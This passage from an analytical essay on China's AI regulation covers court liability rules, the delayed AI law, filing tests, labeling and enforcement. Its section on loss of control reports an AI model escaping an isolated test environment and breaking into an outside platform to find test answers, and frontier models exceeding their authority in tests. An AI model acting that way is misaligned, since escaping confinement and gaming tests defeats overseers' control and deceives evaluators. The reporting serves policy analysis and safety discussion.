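The opinion partly meets Pan's objection. It does not let a company use "the machine did it" as a general excuse, and its test of fault includes the design choices Pan emphasizes. But the court also applies the safe-harbour rule by analogy, because the drafters thought infringement by generative AI closely resembled older kinds of online infringement, a resemblance Pan denies. If the teacher lost a job before discovering the false statement, Article 7 gives no clear claim against the provider for that loss. For this kind of harm, the notice rule works much like leniency for a first violation, except that the victim bears the loss from the provider's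 first mistake.

*技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article in the court's newspaper, reports the adjudication committee's view that companies cannot take profits without taking responsibility. The committee said courts might apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which makes a service provider liable, even if no one has notified it, when it knew or should have known that a user was infringing someone's rights. This rule helps when the infringement is obvious, but it fits the teacher's case badly because the model generated the false conviction and no user set out to defame anyone.

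A victim's ability to prove a claim may matter as much as the standard of liability. The developer has the algorithm and the platform has the records, so the victim often has no evidence to show a judge. If a company refuses without good reason to produce a document it holds, the opinion lets the court accept the victim's account of what the document contains. In copyright cases, a developer that denies infringement must provide evidence about its training data and process. Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the business outlet Yicai (2026) that this amounted to courts piercing the "black box" of AI. These rules might help people like the teacher more than stricter liability that they could never prove.

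The opinion is most lenient towards open-source developers, who publish their code for others to use. If they provide free code modules and disclose the modules' functions and safety risks, a court may find them not liable when someone else uses the modules to infringe. According to Yicai, the drafters reasoned that these developers earn nothing from the licence and have little control over later users. Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, told Guangming Online (2026) that the opinion gives open-source AI room for error.

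The court treats a developer's lack of control as a reason to excuse it, while Chen and the security agencies see it as part of the danger. The minister's article warns that outsiders can take over the device permissions of popular open-source AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks using other software. Civil courts cannot settle this disagreement, since they usually become involved after someone has been harmed.

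### Loss of control over advanced systems

Xi told the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, and that measures against loss of control must keep pace with the technology. Xinhua's commentary *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) treats these aims as compatible with fast development, comparing AI to a horse that should run both quickly and steadily.

In August the Ministry of State Security (2026) publicly described an OpenAI model that escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into an outside platform to find the test answers. The testers had switched off some of its safety limits. The ministry warned of severe consequences if AI systems behaved this way in government, finance or energy, and advised users not to give AI tools full access to their devices.

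Hu Naying, who works on AI safety at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, makes a more careful case in *AI越界警示* (2026). In the academy's own tests, some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under particular conditions. Hu says such incidents do not show that AI is generally out of control or has a will of its own, and that tests without the usual safeguards are weak evidence of how models behave in everyday use. But Hu argues that telling a model not to use the internet is no substitute for cutting its connection, and that checking its final answer can miss what it did along the way.

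Hu therefore wants independent testing of highly autonomous models before release, and new assessments after major updates or when a model gains tools or permissions. Companies would report safety incidents, and a person would have to confirm actions involving money, important data or production equipment.

This argument challenges the present rules more than the others for security-first control, because the incidents Hu describes happened during testing, and the Interim Measures apply only once a product reaches the public. Hu also works for the industry ministry's think tank, which makes the argument harder to dismiss as the caution of censors.

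Hu would still match the rules to a model's abilities and the harm it could do. Other advocates of control accept the same principle. Xiong Xiaobiao, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, wants risk assessment and record-keeping before anything goes wrong, but told Procuratorate Daily that regulation should be inclusive and prudent and should not stifle innovation. Zhang Hongshi, head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, argues in the People's Daily article *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) that safety requirements should cover the whole life of an AI system. Zhang also endorses inclusive and prudent supervision, with testing and continuous monitoring for high-risk uses and proportionate measures for low-risk ones.

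A low-risk product may not stay low-risk. A chatbot that explains washing-machine manuals needs little supervision. But if its maker lets it order spare parts with the customer's bank card, Hu's proposals would require a new assessment and human approval of each payment, even if the chatbot had never given a wrong answer.

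## What legislation and enforcement show

Both sides can quote official speeches that support them. The state's legislative plans and its treatment of companies are better evidence because they show what officials do when development and security conflict.

### The draft law that disappeared

Each year the State Council publishes a legislative work plan setting out what ministries should draft. *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), the annex to that year's plan, sorts bills into two lists. The submission list contains 17 bills that the State Council intended to send to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, each with a named drafting body. The preparatory list contains another 34 with no named drafters, including the "draft AI law". No ministry was therefore publicly responsible for drafting the AI law, and there was no deadline.

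A bill on the preparatory list can still become law. A national development planning law was on that list in 2023, had moved to the submission list by 2025, and passed in 2026. A telecommunications law was also on the preparatory list in 2023 and was still there in 2026.

The State Council's 2024 legislative plan again listed an AI law as preparatory, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025) no longer lists it. Instead, at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture, the government promises to advance "legislative work" on the healthy development of AI (推进人工智能健康发展立法工作). Ministries could keep that promise without drafting an AI law, for example by preparing amendments to other statutes, such as the one that added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The government published only an abridged version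 of the plan, so ministries may have received assignments that the public did not see.

The wording became more ambitious on 11 May 2026, when the State Council promised in a new plan to "accelerate comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence" (translated by Sun, 2026, in *Ctrl+AI+Reg*). "Comprehensive" suggests something broader than amendments, but the sentence contains no named bill or date. It also includes a second task, improving separate laws on matters such as data, computing power and supply-chain security.

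The legislature published its own plan the same day and committed itself to less. The Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) lists 15 bills for further review and 19 for a first review. AI appears only among the preparatory items, which include the telecommunications law by title but AI only as a general area for legislation, alongside online violence and support for agriculture. The "relevant parties" should carry out research and drafting, and the committee will schedule a review "as circumstances allow" (视情安排审议), so the plan does not require it to review any AI legislation in 2026.

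Officials had been even more cautious in March. In its work report, the Standing Committee promised to strengthen research on AI legislation, according to the Global Times (2026), and the justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up that research. The main push since then has come from the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency. On 31 July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, said China should speed up work on an AI law and offer a model of governance with Chinese characteristics, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. Jiang also spoke of a "dynamic balance" between development and security, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026).

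Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November Wang Ruomeng, another official at the planning agency, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation (基础性综合性立法), which would form the main framework of China's AI rules. Although the agency can press for such a bill, it has no power to put it to a vote.

Lawmakers may have chosen the delay. In July 2024 Wang Hongyu, who directs research at the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, set out a phased approach in a speech recorded by the newsletter Geopolitechs. Courts and lawmakers would first extend existing law to AI, for instance to the use of copyrighted works in training. Local governments or the State Council would regulate particular uses, as they had with self-driving cars, and narrow statutes or amendments would deal with urgent problems. Wang warned that China could lose its competitive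 position if it pursued safety too far, and cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of every motor vehicle. Geopolitechs predicted that no AI law would pass for at least two to three years, and so far none has.

Zhi Zhenfeng, the CASS scholar who wants room for error, also favours this order. Zhi told Legal Daily that a unified law should wait until lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how the present rules are working. These conditions are sensible, but AI changes so fast that lawmakers could postpone a law indefinitely by saying they do not understand it yet.

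Wang gives the tolerant side's reasons for waiting, but the delay does not clearly favour that side. The expert drafts would have given companies published lists of minor violations that go unpunished, and sandboxes with reduced liability. Without a statute, companies have neither at national level, and supporters of strict control do not get the heavy fines in those drafts. The CAC still has its own department rules and wide discretion in applying them.

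### How filing works

Filing is the most demanding of those rules, and it applies to public services that could sway opinion or mobilize people. A company with its own model has to show how the model behaves, while a company that builds its product on a model someone else has already filed can usually just register with the local cyberspace office.

The company first tests the model itself or hires a laboratory to do so. The February 2024 standards document on training data also lists 31 risks to test for, beginning with violations of the core socialist values. The tester draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. In two further tests, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of the questions it should answer.

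The limit on refusals means that a company cannot pass by making its chatbot silent on politics, because the questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes. The company has to train the model to give acceptable answers. A national standard on the same subject succeeded the document in November 2025.

The company then submits its assessment to the provincial cyberspace office, which reviews it and passes the application to the CAC in Beijing for a decision. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2025) report that specialized CAC teams also audited companies' models directly, focusing on whether they answered politically sensitive questions appropriately.

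These thresholds allow some error, which the slogans leave out. A model can give unacceptable answers to one test question in ten and still pass. But this tolerance covers the model's error rate before launch, so a provider can't count on leniency if a particular forbidden answer reaches a user afterwards.

Approvals have risen quickly. Singer and Sheehan count 64 generative AI services filed in 2023 and 238 in 2024, for a total of 302, and the CAC's count had passed 600 by November 2025. Singer and Sheehan attribute the faster pace to officials' growing confidence that they can control what models produce. The growth could also reflect more applications, or companies learning what the examiners want. In any case, with this many approvals, filing is not keeping all but a few giants off the market.

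### Labels, campaigns and penalties

The labeling rules of September 2025 apply after launch and cover platforms and users as well as the AI companies that must attach the visible and hidden labels. Platforms that distribute content must check for the hidden label and, if they find none but detect signs of AI, mark the item as suspected AI content. Users must declare any AI-generated material they post.

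The one notable concession is that a provider may give a user a file without the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labeling it. The provider must then keep records for at least six months. This suits a film studio that does not want a notice across every frame. But unlabeled material can also reach the public this way, and officials will then have to find the user who failed to label it.

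The CAC also enforces its rules through campaigns, in which its offices and the platforms concentrate on one kind of abuse for a few months. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. The targets included unfiled products, tools that "undress" people in photographs, and lessons in making fake videos. In June the CAC reported that the first phase had led to action against more than 3,500 AI products and some 3,700 accounts, and to the removal of over 960,000 items of illegal or harmful content.

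Those numbers are large, but they are a poor measure of severity. "Action" against a product could mean closing it permanently or taking it offline until the company files its paperwork, and the totals do not separate the two. Platforms also remove much of the material themselves, so a high count may reflect how thoroughly they searched.

In 2024 the cyberspace office in Nanchuan, a district of Chongqing, penalized an AI writing website called Kaishanhou (开山猴) for generating illegal content. The office issued a warning, ordered the site to improve its content checks, and suspended its updates and AI writing function for 15 days, but did not impose a fine. A warning is a formal penalty, so if this was the operator's first violation, the office did not exempt it from punishment. But the suspension was temporary, and the site could return if it fixed its faults.

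Officials treated a user much more harshly. In May 2023 police in Pingliang, Gansu province, announced that they had detained a man surnamed Hong on suspicion of using ChatGPT to write false reports of a fatal train crash, which spread through more than 20 accounts. Hong could not benefit from the rule on not penalizing first violations because this was a criminal investigation. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with the limits of that rule.

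The public record omits evidence of both strict and lenient enforcement. The CAC publishes the services that complete filing, but not the applications it refuses or those that companies abandon. If it approved 238 services in a year, outsiders couldn't tell whether 250 or 2,500 had applied. Private warnings rarely become public. Waived penalties are normally not announced, so the cases that would best support the claim that regulators are tolerant are the hardest to find.

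The state also controls AI companies in ways that a count of fines or filings would miss. After DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up, released a model in early 2025 that rivalled the best American ones, provincial officials reportedly began to screen investors before they could meet its leaders. Singer and Sheehan also cite reports that some employees handed in their passports because they had access to possible state secrets. The company had done nothing wrong, but it had become important enough for the state to guard.

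### Rival readings from outside China

Singer and Sheehan attribute the shifts between growth and control to how confident China's leaders feel about the country's technology and how well the economy is doing. In their account, leaders loosen the rules when they feel weak and tighten them when they feel strong.

| Period | Conditions | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Growth around 6.5 percent; leaders think China is catching up | Heavy investment, few rules |
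| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Growth of 8.4 percent in 2021; Chinese firms lead in facial recognition | Action against platforms; rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | ChatGPT comes as a shock; growth of 3.1 percent in 2022 | Softer Interim Measures; AI law delayed |
| "Crossroads", since early 2025 | DeepSeek restores confidence; the economy stays weak | Wider use of AI, with new labeling rules |

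The scheme accounts well for the softening of the Interim Measures, which came a month after youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent. It also offers a reason why the planning agency, which is responsible for growth, gained influence over the CAC when growth became urgent.

The theory that confidence leads to control fits the AI law less well. The draft law first appeared in the State Council's plan in 2023, when leaders supposedly felt behind, and disappeared from it in May 2025, a few months after DeepSeek had restored their confidence. The theory would suggest the opposite order. A defender could reply that plans lag behind events and that the stronger wording of 2026 is the delayed result. But with only four periods to compare, almost any theory can be made to fit if the length of the lag is flexible.

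The "Go-Go" years also fit Singer and Sheehan's account poorly. They argue that technological confidence and economic growth moved together until 2025, but in this first period the economy grew steadily while leaders thought the technology lagged. The rules stayed light, which suggests that confidence about technology matters more than growth. That would favour tighter control now, but the weak economy favours lighter rules, and Singer and Sheehan leave the outcome open. AI was still outpacing the wider economy in July 2026, when planning officials reported growth above 30 percent in AI-related industries and admitted that the wider economy still faced difficulties, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal.

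Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, doubts that China's AI rules are as strict as they look. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she argues that they mainly signal support to industry and coordinate the people and agencies involved, while offering the public little protection. She expects this leniency to give Chinese firms a short-term advantage, but sees a risk that regulators will react too late to a serious accident.

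Much of the later evidence supports Zhang's claim. China still has no general AI law, and the Supreme People's Court's notice rule favours providers over the people their chatbots defame. But labelling rules and the campaign against "undressing" tools, which both came after Zhang wrote, protect ordinary people, at least when officials enforce them. The claim also applies more to injury and compensation than to political content, where a company has to satisfy examiners before it can reach the public.

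Other readings, such as Kawashima's account of the CAC, put political control first. The best evidence for this view is the filing tests, in which officials chose to audit chatbots' answers on politics when they could have concentrated on whether chatbots give safe medical advice. Yet an agency that cared only about control would have little reason to approve hundreds of chatbots, any of which might say something forbidden.

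Singer and Sheehan suggest that a forbidden remark about Taiwan in a private conversation with a chatbot threatens the party less than a post that millions share. If they are right, officials can approve chatbots that occasionally make political errors and still crack down on the same words once they spread. The treatment of Hong and the duties on platforms fit this explanation. The Kaishanhou case fits it less well, since the office suspended the site for content it had generated.
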